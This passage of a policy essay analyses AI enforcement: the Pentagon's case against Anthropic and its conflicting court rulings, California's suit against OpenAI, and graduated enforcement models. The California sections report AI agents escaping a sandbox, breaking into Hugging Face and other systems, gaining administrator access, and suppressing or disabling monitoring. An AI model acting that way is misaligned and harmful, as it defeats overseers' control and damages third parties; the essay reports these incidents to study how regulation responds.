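| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the risk is | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion of national security systems | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation of information technology |
| Notice to the firm | Not required by the statute | Required beforehand, unless national security is urgent |
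| Milder measures | Must not be reasonably available | Must not be reasonably available |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | Unlawful (August 27) | Lawful, by two votes to one (September 25) |

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, made the security argument in a four-page memo dated March 2. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed the company's red lines. He wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, wanted a say in operational decisions and had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. Its leaders had also questioned the use of Claude in an operation.

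A better version of the argument is that a commander has to know that a tool will work, and a company that reserves the right to forbid lawful uses makes that uncertain, even if its motives are good rather than hostile. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes this case on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, which had supported the Pentagon in court. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy a different model, but the lawsuits were about whether it also justified the label, the orders to everybody else, and the lack of warning.

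### Judge Lin and the three factors

Judge Rita Lin decided the San Francisco case without a trial because the important facts were not in dispute. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) applies the *Mathews* test to the right to a hearing. The test weighs what the company stands to lose, the risk of a mistake, and the government's interest in acting without more procedure.

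Harm to a company's reputation creates a constitutional right to a hearing only if the company also loses a legal right. Lin found that Anthropic had suffered both, because the government had labeled an American company an adversary and taken away its right to compete for federal work. Anthropic estimated that the orders would cost it at least half of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients, and would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government did not rebut these estimates but pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because she had suspended the orders on March 26.

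The risk of a mistake was high, since officials had already made one. Michael's memo was the only analysis behind the designation, and its main fear was that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in military use. According to evidence the government did not dispute, Anthropic cannot do this. It hands over a finished model, which the Pentagon or a contractor runs. Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts, alter the model or switch it off. To change anything, it must train a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before anyone uses it.

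The Pentagon could have learned this by asking, but Anthropic did not see the factual basis for the designation until after it had sued. On March 17 Michael told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he submitted a second declaration without that claim. The government then relied on a narrower concern, that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future model. Lin answered that the Pentagon decides when to install a new model, so it had time to hear the company first. The government also accepted that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

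On the third factor, Lin agreed that national security can justify acting before a hearing. Her example was a suspected terrorist group that would move its money if the government warned it before freezing its accounts. She found no comparable urgency here. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon also wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency. Secrecy did not rule out a prior hearing either, because the government later filed its entire record in public.

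Lin thought the government should at least have told Anthropic what it was considering, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it answer in writing.

Lin also found that the orders punished Anthropic for criticizing the government, which violated the First Amendment, and that openly refusing a contract term is not sabotage by an adversary under the statute. Hegseth had given no reasons for rejecting milder measures. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating the contract. The government conceded that no statute let Hegseth forbid contractors to deal with Anthropic, but it never withdrew his order doing so. Lin set the designation aside and granted an injunction, but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude by lawful means.

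### The D.C. Circuit's answer

The 2018 Act sends challenges directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. On April 8 three of its judges refused to suspend the exclusion while they considered the case. They weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They did so without yet deciding whether the exclusion was lawful, and they shortened the wait by hearing the case on May 19.

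The Pentagon meanwhile considered Anthropic's objections to the exclusion. By June 4 it had told the company that the exclusion would stand, and Anthropic challenged that decision too. Other parts of the government were becoming more open to working with the company. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use it.

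At the May hearing, two of the three judges seemed to think AI's unpredictability was reason enough for concern. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas: "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work." That remark alone would apply to every AI supplier, but Katsas's September opinion for the court relied on facts about Anthropic in particular.

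In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), he and Judge Neomi Rao rejected all of Anthropic's challenges. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform. On the right to a hearing, the majority held that the Pentagon needed only to notify Anthropic promptly, with reasons, and then let it contest the exclusion. The majority also held that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supports regulating AI.

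The majority also held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without bad intentions. It considered what Anthropic does, "not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was aiming at "nefarious actors" who use deception. She wrote that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable becomes a risk. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, quotes her at length and warns that suppliers can no longer rely on their own contract terms.

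The two courts could both be right about the statutes, because one law uses the word "adversary" and the other uses "any person". Their accounts of the facts are harder to reconcile. Lin examined one refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. She described the dispute over the military operation as a question that an Anthropic executive had put to a software vendor, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the February orders that the company had no objection. The D.C. Circuit saw such episodes as a reasonable basis for doubt. It was deferring to the Pentagon's judgment of the danger, whereas Lin thought the record showed that the stated danger was a pretext.

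The courts also disagree about when the hearing must take place. On August 18 the D.C. Circuit itself had ruled for Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. As Lin summarized that ruling, the government must give notice and a chance to reply before applying such a label unless it shows a particular need for urgency. Under the 2018 Act, the head of the agency decides whether the matter is urgent. If judges accept that decision with little scrutiny, the agency head can postpone any hearing by invoking urgency.

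On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would agree, because it had overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the full court acts, the September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. Lin's ruling covers the wider orders, which applied to civilian agencies and contractors' private business.

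### Speed or retaliation

The mistake about remote access in Anthropic's case supports the easy conclusion that quick sanctions produce errors, especially since it would have been very easy to avoid. Michael and Amodei had been emailing since December, and one more email asking whether Anthropic could switch off a model in military use would have removed the memo's main argument. The Pentagon could have sent its concerns on Monday, read the reply on Wednesday and still acted within a week of the deadline.

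But a hearing might not have changed the result. Hegseth had called his decision "final" three days before Michael dated the memo. When the Pentagon reconsidered in the spring, it kept the exclusion even though it already knew about the mistake. A firm needs an outside judge when the official has already made up his mind, and the fairness of an enforcement-first system that hears objections afterwards depends on how quickly it hears them. Lin suspended the orders 17 days after Anthropic sued, before most of the predicted losses could occur. The D.C. Circuit took six and a half months to rule on the exclusion, which stayed in force throughout.

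Defenders of enforcement-first can also object that the Pentagon case was never an example of their approach, because they want quick sanctions for breaking known rules and Anthropic broke no rule by declining a contract. That objection is fair, and it bears on the courts' main disagreement. They differed over whether the Pentagon was only choosing a supplier, and so owed Anthropic little procedure, or was punishing the company, and so owed it a good deal. The exclusion from Pentagon systems looks like purchasing, but the ban on contractors' private dealings with Anthropic does not, because it had no connection with what the military bought.

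Even so, defenders of enforcement-first cannot dismiss the case entirely. Whatever the officials' motives, the orders were so easy to use against a critic because they rested on thin evidence, took effect immediately and allowed a hearing only later. If a legislature gives a regulator these powers for good purposes, the regulator's successors will have them too.

The case is a poor guide to whether such sanctions improve companies' conduct. Lin read one government filing as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the designation simply by accepting the Pentagon's terms on February 27. If so, complying would not have lowered the chance of a sanction, and under the deterrence model such a sanction does not deter. If the D.C. Circuit is right that the refusal was the reason for the exclusion, the exclusion clearly signals to suppliers that they should accept whatever terms the Pentagon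 considers essential. Whether that is desirable depends on the terms. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of AI companies said that the orders discouraged professional debate about AI's risks.

Two kinds of evidence could help distinguish speed from retaliation. The first is what officials wrote before the dispute became public. Lin found no documented supply-chain concern about Anthropic in several years of cooperation, apart from a vendor's report dated two days after Hegseth's threat, which gave no evidence of the risks he later cited. The second is how the Pentagon treats other AI suppliers. Retaliation becomes the more likely explanation if it has accepted similar limits from a company that did not criticize it, while the D.C. Circuit's account becomes more convincing if it has refused such limits from every supplier.

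The Pentagon could also test its remaining security argument by having a laboratory plant a hidden flaw in a model and checking whether the Pentagon's own testers find it. If they usually do, the Pentagon had time to warn Anthropic. If they usually miss it, a poisoned update is a more serious risk than Lin allowed, though that risk would apply to other suppliers too.

None of this would show how often quick exclusions go wrong in general. Ordinary contractor suspensions would be better evidence, because officials impose them at once and hear from the contractor within weeks. The share that officials lift after reading the reply would roughly indicate how often they act on a mistake, although some contractors with good answers never reply.

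### What California alleges

OpenAI announced on July 21 that one of its AI agents had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated testing environment, and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating after the attack and sued OpenAI on November 16.

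Almost everything the state says about OpenAI's conduct is still an allegation. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack that lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents working together. The state says OpenAI had deliberately removed safeguards from the models it was testing and, in the preceding weeks, had ignored or missed signs that agents were getting out. By its own account, OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. The complaint lists other intrusions, including one into a foreign government's health databases and one in which agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems.

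California has sued OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its operating company but, unlike Florida, has not sued Sam Altman. It claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading customers and the public about how well it contained and monitored its experiments, and that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance.

Of the two, the deception claim is more conventional. A court can compare any promise of constant oversight with what OpenAI did, without deciding how safe an AI test must be. The claim is also the state's best answer to the complaint that it is applying old, vague laws to a new technology, since a company knows what it has promised.

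The nuisance claim is harder to make. Under California law, a public nuisance must affect a whole community or a considerable number of people at the same time, and the July attack directly hit one company. The state replies that anyone with an internet-connected computer could be next. In the best-known modern precedent, *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. But that paint was already on the walls of many houses, while here the court would have to treat the risk of future escapes as a present harm.

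### OpenAI's research as evidence

A company's knowledge matters to both claims, and much of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI. As Boone reported, Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites a research report, published a month later, which found that AI models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The complaint also cites a warning by current and former employees that humans could soon lose control of AI irreversibly, and notes that OpenAI has been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

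A safety regulator would want every developer to produce publications like these. A rival's lawyers could reasonably conclude from the complaint that it is safer not to study such problems, or not to publish the findings. Coors faced the same problem after it reported its own emissions.

Yet the state could hardly leave this evidence out, because to prove deception it has to show that OpenAI's public assurances differed from what the company knew. A rule that shielded all published research would let a company reassure customers in one document and admit the danger in another.

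California's deception and nuisance claims probably have opposite effects on what other companies disclose, as the two kinds of shareholder lawsuit seem to. If California wins mainly on deception, developers will have more reason to publish, because that claim penalizes concealment. They will have less reason to publish if California wins mainly on nuisance and the court relies on what OpenAI knew, as in the lead paint case.

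OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that since the attack OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for recognizing when agents depart from its instructions or goals. He added that the company had worked constructively with Bonta's office.

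Other laboratories have the same problem. This does not excuse OpenAI if it misled people, but it is a reasonable objection to the remedy, since an order against one company leaves its competitors free to run the same tests. It also raises a question about fairness, because an Anthropic model got into three outside organizations during testing and California did not sue Anthropic alongside OpenAI. There may be good reasons, such as the scale of the Hugging Face attack or the quality of each company's answers, but the state has not had to explain its choice.

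### A small penalty and two larger remedies

According to the state, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had disclosed only 27 incidents. The Unfair Competition Law allows a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two defendants, the maximum would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

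A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue earns that in about four minutes.

The court might count violations differently. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, counting each misleading communication as a violation. If a court found that OpenAI had misled a million Californians and counted one violation per person, the maximum for a single defendant would be $2.5 billion. Nobody can predict which method a judge would choose, so OpenAI has poor notice of the penalty it risks and other developers have little guidance.

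An injunction could matter more than the penalty because it would govern how OpenAI develops its models. A judge could require stronger sandboxes, continuous monitoring or outside inspection, or halt certain tests until those are in place. Delaying a leading model by a few weeks could cost OpenAI far more than $400,000. The injunction would also apply to later models, and violating it would be contempt of court. The lead paint companies settled in 2019 for $305 million, which was not a fine but mostly a substitute for the cost of removing the hazard.

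The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from practices the state calls risky. The amount grows with the gain, so a rich company can't treat it as a small fixed fee. But this remedy is hard to apply to experimental models that OpenAI was testing and not selling. The state would have to show which later sales came from unsafe tests, and how much less OpenAI would have earned if it had tested carefully. Because the remedy takes only the gain, it fully deters violations only if they are certain to be detected.

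OpenAI will get a hearing before any of this happens, but it has no right to a jury. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that defendants have no such right when the government sues under the Unfair Competition Law for both an injunction and civil penalties. In the meantime, the procedure protects the company but not the public, since the tests that the state calls dangerous can continue unless OpenAI stops them or a judge steps in early.

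### Why OpenAI told California so little

The state accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. The state says OpenAI answered subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) with some public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders describing selected incidents, but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. The European Commission had also found the documents that OpenAI volunteered about the July attack insufficient.

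Fear of sanctions would explain this well. A company that expects a lawsuit has good reason to let its lawyers control what it hands over, and the documents OpenAI shared seem to have been mostly ones that outsiders had already seen. OpenAI had published a good deal about its own failures before the state sued. On this view, the threat of punishment made a fairly open company more secretive, and more subpoenas would make the next company even more secretive.

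On the opposite view, OpenAI would have kept the full list to itself anyway, because the list is embarrassing and might alarm customers. The best evidence for this is that the company reported 80 incidents to an office with the power to demand the number. If the state had relied on blog posts, it might still believe there had been 27.

Neither explanation covers the state's most worrying allegation, that OpenAI did not know about the attack until the victim called. If OpenAI's monitoring missed some escapes and kept no record of them, neither immunity nor a subpoena would reveal them, and the remedy is a duty to monitor.

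OpenAI may also have a stronger defense than the complaint suggests. The gap between 80 and 27 could come from different definitions, since the larger number might include agents that briefly reached a website they should not have. No general law requires a developer to publish every such event. A company may also lawfully object to an overly broad subpoena.

The list of incidents, with dates and consequences, would settle much of this. If the undisclosed incidents were trivial, OpenAI had set a sensible threshold for disclosure, but if some resembled the Hugging Face attack, it had been concealing serious failures. The dates of its disclosures also matter. If OpenAI published regularly until the first subpoena and then stopped, it was probably reacting to the threat of a sanction. If it disclosed most of its incidents only after the subpoenas arrived, it had to be compelled.

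Comparing what OpenAI told the attorney general with what it told outside safety researchers, who cannot punish it, would also help show why it withheld information. Fear of sanctions is the likely reason if the researchers got a complete account and the attorney general got a redacted one, but not if the researchers also got a partial account.

Bonta could test this most directly by promising not to use the list to calculate penalties, while remaining free to use it in seeking an injunction. If OpenAI then handed over the list, fear of the penalty had been holding it back. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because the company might still fear the injunction, other states' lawsuits or its customers' reaction. Bonta could rule out some of those reasons by keeping the list confidential. If OpenAI still refused, a judge would have to order it to produce the list, which the court can do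 now that the state has sued.

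## Graduated enforcement as a middle course

The Pentagon began with almost the harshest measure it had against Anthropic, while California spent nearly four months on an investigation that OpenAI, by the state's account, obstructed. A regulator could instead begin with questions and turn to harsher measures only if the company does not respond. Supporters of graduated enforcement say that it combines the two approaches in sequence. Every firm first gets the notice and chance to explain that defenders of procedural fairness want, and a firm that does not respond then faces sanctions as severe as any that defenders of enforcement-first want.

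### The enforcement pyramid

The best-known version comes from Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive regulation*. Ian Ayres is an American law professor, and John Braithwaite is one of the researchers who studied Australian nursing homes. They drew a regulator's measures as a pyramid, with the mildest at the wide base because the regulator should use them most often:

1. persuasion, in which an official explains the rule and asks the firm to comply;
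2. a warning letter;
3. a civil penalty;
4. a criminal penalty;
5. suspension of the firm's license;
6. permanent loss of the license.

The regulator starts with the mildest measures, moves to harsher ones if the firm does not comply, and returns to milder ones when it does. According to *Responsive regulation in practice* (van der Heijden, 2020), mild measures are likely to work only as long as the regulator is able and willing to use the most severe one. The intermediate measures help make that threat believable. Plant operators know that a regulator whose only real penalty is closing a plant will rarely use it, as in Gujarat.

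Starting with the mildest measures takes few resources, and many firms will comply once someone explains the rule. A firm that has refused several reasonable requests also has weaker grounds to complain when it is penalized.

The enforcement pyramid ranks sanctions by severity but does not specify what a regulator must prove, or to whom, before moving up a level. An official could go through all six levels in a month on weak evidence. Graduated enforcement is therefore procedurally fair only if the law attaches a safeguard to each level.

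Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed "enforced self-regulation", in which a firm writes its own rules and a public authority approves and then enforces them. California's SB 53 comes close to this, except that no official approves a developer's framework before it takes effect. Such approval would stop a developer from writing vague promises.

### What escalation does to pollution and fines

The strongest evidence for escalation comes from American air pollution regulation. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018) studied about 108,000 industrial plants regulated under the Clean Air Act between 2007 and 2013. The EPA can label a plant with serious or repeated violations a "high priority violator". The label brings more inspections, deadlines, and fines that average about 13 times those of ordinary violators. A plant loses the label only after resolving every outstanding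 violation.

Blundell and colleagues could not observe what would happen without this system, so they built a model of it. Each quarter, the regulator decides whether to inspect a plant, and may then find violations, fine the plant and change its status. A plant in violation decides whether to invest in cleaner equipment, which makes a return to compliance more likely. It compares the cost with the inspections and fines it expects if it waits. From the timing of real investments, the economists inferred how much plants dislike investing, being inspected and being fined. The most common type of plant disliked investing as much as a $450,000 fine.

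They then changed the fines in the model and let the plants respond. The figures are averages per plant per quarter.

| Fines in the model | Average fine | Pollution damage | Plants with the high-priority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating, as in reality | $320 | $1.53 million | 1.4% |
| Equal for all violators, same total | $320 | $4.04 million | 30.8% |
| Equal for all violators, pollution held constant | $1,980 | $1.53 million | 2.8% |
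| High-priority fines doubled | $360 | $1.48 million | 1.0% |
| Full damage charged from the first violation | $55,240 | $1.32 million | 1.7% |

Without escalation, pollution damage rises by 164% if total fines stay the same. To keep pollution where it was, the regulator would have to collect 519% more in fines.

Escalating fines can prompt a repair that equal fines with the same total would not. Suppose a plant will close next year, expects two inspections before then, and will fail both unless it makes a $450,000 repair after the first. If the fine for each failure is $260,000, the plant skips the repair, pays $520,000 in fines and keeps polluting. If the first fine is $20,000 and the second $500,000, it makes the repair, and the regulator collects only $20,000. Escalation thus applies marginal deterrence over time. It also sorts plants, because those with cheap repairs make them early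 and only the reluctant ones face the large fines.

Steeper escalation adds little. Doubling the high-priority fines cuts pollution damage by only about 3%.

The last row of the table is closest to an enforcement-first policy. It produces the least pollution, about 14% below the actual system, but with fines 173 times as high. Escalation, which deliberately goes easy on first violations, is therefore the better policy only if large fines are hard to impose, for instance because firms fight them or politicians object.

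The model also provides little evidence on whether escalation prevents the first breach, which is an important limitation for AI. Violations in the model begin more or less at random, and plants decide whether to invest only once they are in violation, so it measures how escalation speeds up repairs. The exact percentages are uncertain too, because the model assumes that plants correctly predict how the regulator will behave.

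### Direct tests of responsive regulation

Studies of the pyramid itself give mixed results. Van der Heijden began with more than a thousand articles and found 30 that had directly assessed responsive regulation, covering 24 separate cases. Responsive regulation did better than the alternative in eight cases, half of them without figures, and worse in six. In the other ten, the result depended on how officials applied it or there was no clear difference.

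A Florida program against sales tax evasion is one of the clearest successes. *Enhanced enforcement outcomes through a responsive regulation approach to sales tax enforcement* (2017) describes how officials worked closely with businesses and put off harsher measures for those that cooperated. Officials in the Chinese province of Jiangsu also succeeded, but they reversed the pyramid. They enforced a new energy-efficiency rule strictly at first and relaxed once they knew which firms were willing to comply. The strict start showed firms that the rule was real and what it required, which suggests that early strictness can sometimes clarify a new rule.

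Some of the inconsistency may arise because regulators seldom follow the theory. Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, asked firms how a regulator had reacted to them during investigations and found little evidence that it became tougher or milder in response to their conduct. Where it did, they found slight evidence of better behavior and none of better attitudes. In the laboratory, where escalation did happen, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) found that participants' compliance responded less sharply than economic theory predicts.

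Supporters read the record more favorably. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, tells governments that there is "strong evidence" for responsive regulation over uniform sanctioning of every violation. The Clean Air Act results support this claim, which compares responsive regulation only with uniform sanctioning. On his own website, in a page titled *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite lists the review by Simpson and her colleagues as evidence, but that review, as described earlier, gave only inconsistent support to combining several measures.

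One large experiment tested the base of the pyramid. Short, Toffel and colleagues (2026), in *Sending a Message*, worked with the EPA to write to 20,000 California building contractors who lacked a required certificate for work with lead paint. Another 5,000 got no letter. Four months later, 4.0% of contractors who got plain information had obtained the certificate, compared with 0.2% of those who got no letter. The rate was 4.8% when the letter added that the EPA prioritized inspections of uncertified firms and that many inspected firms paid penalties. It was only 3.3% when the letter appealed to protecting children's health, and 2.5% when it mentioned business from Home Depot, a hardware chain.

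A threat worked better than a friendly appeal, even though the EPA inspected fewer than one in 200 renovators a year. The threat worked better than plain information only among contractors who had never held a certificate. Those whose certificate had lapsed responded just as well to a simple reminder, perhaps because they already knew how rare inspections were. Large AI developers probably know their regulator at least as well, so an empty threat is unlikely to change their behavior. The experiment measured only whether contractors filled in an online form, not whether they handled lead paint more carefully.

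### Cure periods, grace periods and temporary orders

Texas's AI law requires a mild first step before a lawsuit. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025) forbids, among other things, developing a system that intentionally aims to encourage self-harm or crime. The attorney general must tell a firm in writing which provisions it has broken, then wait 60 days before suing. He cannot sue if the firm corrects the breach in that time, documents how, and changes its internal policies to prevent another.

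A firm could exploit the 60-day cure period by doing nothing until the letter arrives and then continuing for most of that time. The Act does not limit how many times a firm can use the cure period. A firm that breaks its written promise to the attorney general owes $10,000 to $12,000, while a breach that a court considers incurable costs $80,000 to $200,000. A continuing breach can add up to $40,000 a day, but a rich developer could easily treat all of these sums as a business expense. The state also cannot collect a penalty over a system nobody has deployed, which would exclude an internal model like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face hack. Allowing one cure every few years, and none for concealment, would close most of the loophole.

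The cure period also protects firms less than it seems to, because Texas can sue them under other laws that don't have one. In October 2026 its attorney general, Ken Paxton, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman under consumer protection laws over ChatGPT's safety claims and its treatment of young users (Kite, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*). Under the state's main consumer protection statute, he generally has to give a company only seven days' notice before suing, and he can continue the case even if the company stops the conduct. Klibanoff (2026) notes in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that Elon Musk, a competitor of OpenAI, was funding Paxton's campaign for the US Senate. A cure period would be most useful to a firm that suspects a political motive, but an official with such a motive can sue under a law that doesn't include a cure period.

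South Korea has used a grace period instead. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, but the government said it would not impose fines for at least a year. Every firm gets the same extra time whether or not it has been caught, so a grace period gives firms less reason to wait to be caught than a cure period does. This is sensible when rules are unfamiliar, but a firm could still release its riskiest products during the grace period, or postpone compliance and lobby for an extension. The regulator could discourage this by recording breaches during the grace period and starting with heavier sanctions if they continue afterwards. In Korea the incentive to comply is weak either way, because the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), even for ignoring an order to correct a breach.

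When a case cannot wait, a regulator could reverse the usual sequence by issuing a temporary order and then promptly holding a hearing. The temporary restraining order used in American federal courts is a good model. A judge can issue one without hearing the other side, but it lapses within 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause or the other side consents. The EU's interim ban on AI models has no such limit. With a 14-day limit, a wrongly accused developer would lose two weeks of sales rather than two months.

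A guilty developer could try to outlast the order by withholding its test records, so that the regulator has no new evidence at the hearing. It could also release a slightly altered model under another name. An order can address both tactics by staying in force for as long as the developer refuses access and by covering modified versions.

### If the first failure is the worst

The pyramid assumes that the regulator gets several chances. If a paper mill slightly exceeds its pollution limit, the regulator can notice and the mill can do better next month, but a model that helps someone shut down a hospital's computers may give no earlier warning. In *Really responsive regulation*, Baldwin and Black (2008) raised this objection about catastrophic risks in general, arguing that a regulator may need to go straight to the upper levels. The pyramid also works better with repeated contact, but the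 most advanced developers release only a few major models a year.

Ayres and Braithwaite advise regulators to use the least intrusive response that is "possible and acceptable", so a regulator can start with a harsher one when no mild response is acceptable. This does not help much if the regulator learns of a problem only after it has caused a disaster.

A better reply is to change what triggers escalation. The regulator can escalate when a developer fails to report a near miss, fails to file a required document, or refuses access to a model. Suppose, as in the earlier example of punitive damages, that each of Tarn's releases carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster and a one-in-two chance of a small break-in. If Tarn releases four models a year, the regulator can expect a disaster once every 250 years on average, but two break-ins every year. The EPA already works partly this way,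 since it can give a plant the high-priority label for a substantial failure of testing, record-keeping or reporting.

Refused access is the best of these triggers, because a regulator can see it at once and firms seldom do it by accident. A missing document is just as easy to see but less informative, since firms can have excellent procedures on paper that nobody follows. *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020), a summary of van der Heijden's review, adds that outsiders tend to report breaches that are visible but not very risky, and that regulators are tempted to pursue the easy cases. An AI regulator could therefore spend its time on late forms rather than on riskier breaches.

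Near misses provide the most information about danger, but the regulator usually depends on the developer to report them. Authorities give credit for self-disclosure to encourage reporting, and for the same reason a near miss should move a developer up the enforcement pyramid only if the developer hid it.

The Hugging Face attack gives the reply some support. California alleges that signs of escaping agents had appeared in the preceding weeks, so a regulator with access might have had time to act. But no system that waits for a breach of any kind will prevent a catastrophe that comes without warning. A legislature that takes that possibility seriously needs to require a test before release and make the developer's permission to sell depend on the result.

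### Tarn hides a break-in

Suppose the law requires a developer to report within 15 days if one of its agents gets into an outside computer without permission. On March 1, an agent that the developer Tarn is testing escapes and copies files from a shipping company. Tarn, which already sells a version of the agent, does not report the incident. On April 1, which counts as day 0, the shipping company sends its server logs to the regulator.

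| Day | What triggers the step | What the regulator does | Safeguard for Tarn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The logs | Asks for an explanation within 7 days and orders Tarn to preserve its records | The letter names the rule and encloses the logs |
| 8 | No answer, or an incomplete one | Demands records and access to the agent within 7 days | Tarn can ask a judge to narrow the demand, and its trade secrets stay confidential |
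| 16 | Records that confirm the break-in, or refused access | Issues a warning and a $5 million fine, and allows 14 days to report fully and repair the monitoring | Written reasons, and a hearing before Tarn pays |
| 31 | Tarn has not complied | Adds $1 million for each further day | An independent hearing within 14 days, and a judge can stop the penalty from growing while considering a serious defense |
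| 61 | Tarn still has not complied | Blocks new releases of Tarn's agents and appoints an outside monitor | A hearing beforehand, at which the regulator must show that the breach is more likely than not |
| 91 | Tarn still refuses | Asks a court to ban the agent already on sale | A full hearing, clear and convincing proof, and an end to the ban once Tarn complies |

If the intruder was really another company's agent, Tarn can show this from its own records and the case ends within a week. If Tarn's monitoring missed the escape, Tarn can report and make repairs by day 30 and pay $5 million. Tarn owes the fine even after making repairs because otherwise it would lose nothing by waiting for somebody to complain. If the records show that managers knew and kept quiet, the regulator can skip the 14 days and start the daily penalty after Tarn's hearing.

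If Tarn holds out until day 91 without a serious defense, it owes $65 million, more than the $40 million it stood to gain from skipping its hacking tests in the earlier example. It should not be able to restart the sequence by sending a few more documents before each deadline. Like the plants under the Clean Air Act, it would return to the first step only after resolving everything outstanding. If it hid another incident within three years, enforcement would start with the daily penalty.

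The sequence is too slow if the agent is still breaking into computers. In that case the regulator would ask a judge on day 0 for a 14-day order taking the agent off the market and stopping the tests, and the judge would hear Tarn before the order lapsed. The other steps would continue in the meantime.

Tarn may doubt that the regulator would reach day 91, especially if hospitals or the army use its agent. Prosecutors hesitated over Boeing for similar reasons. The block on new releases is easier to believe, because existing customers keep the product they have while Tarn's rivals release newer ones.
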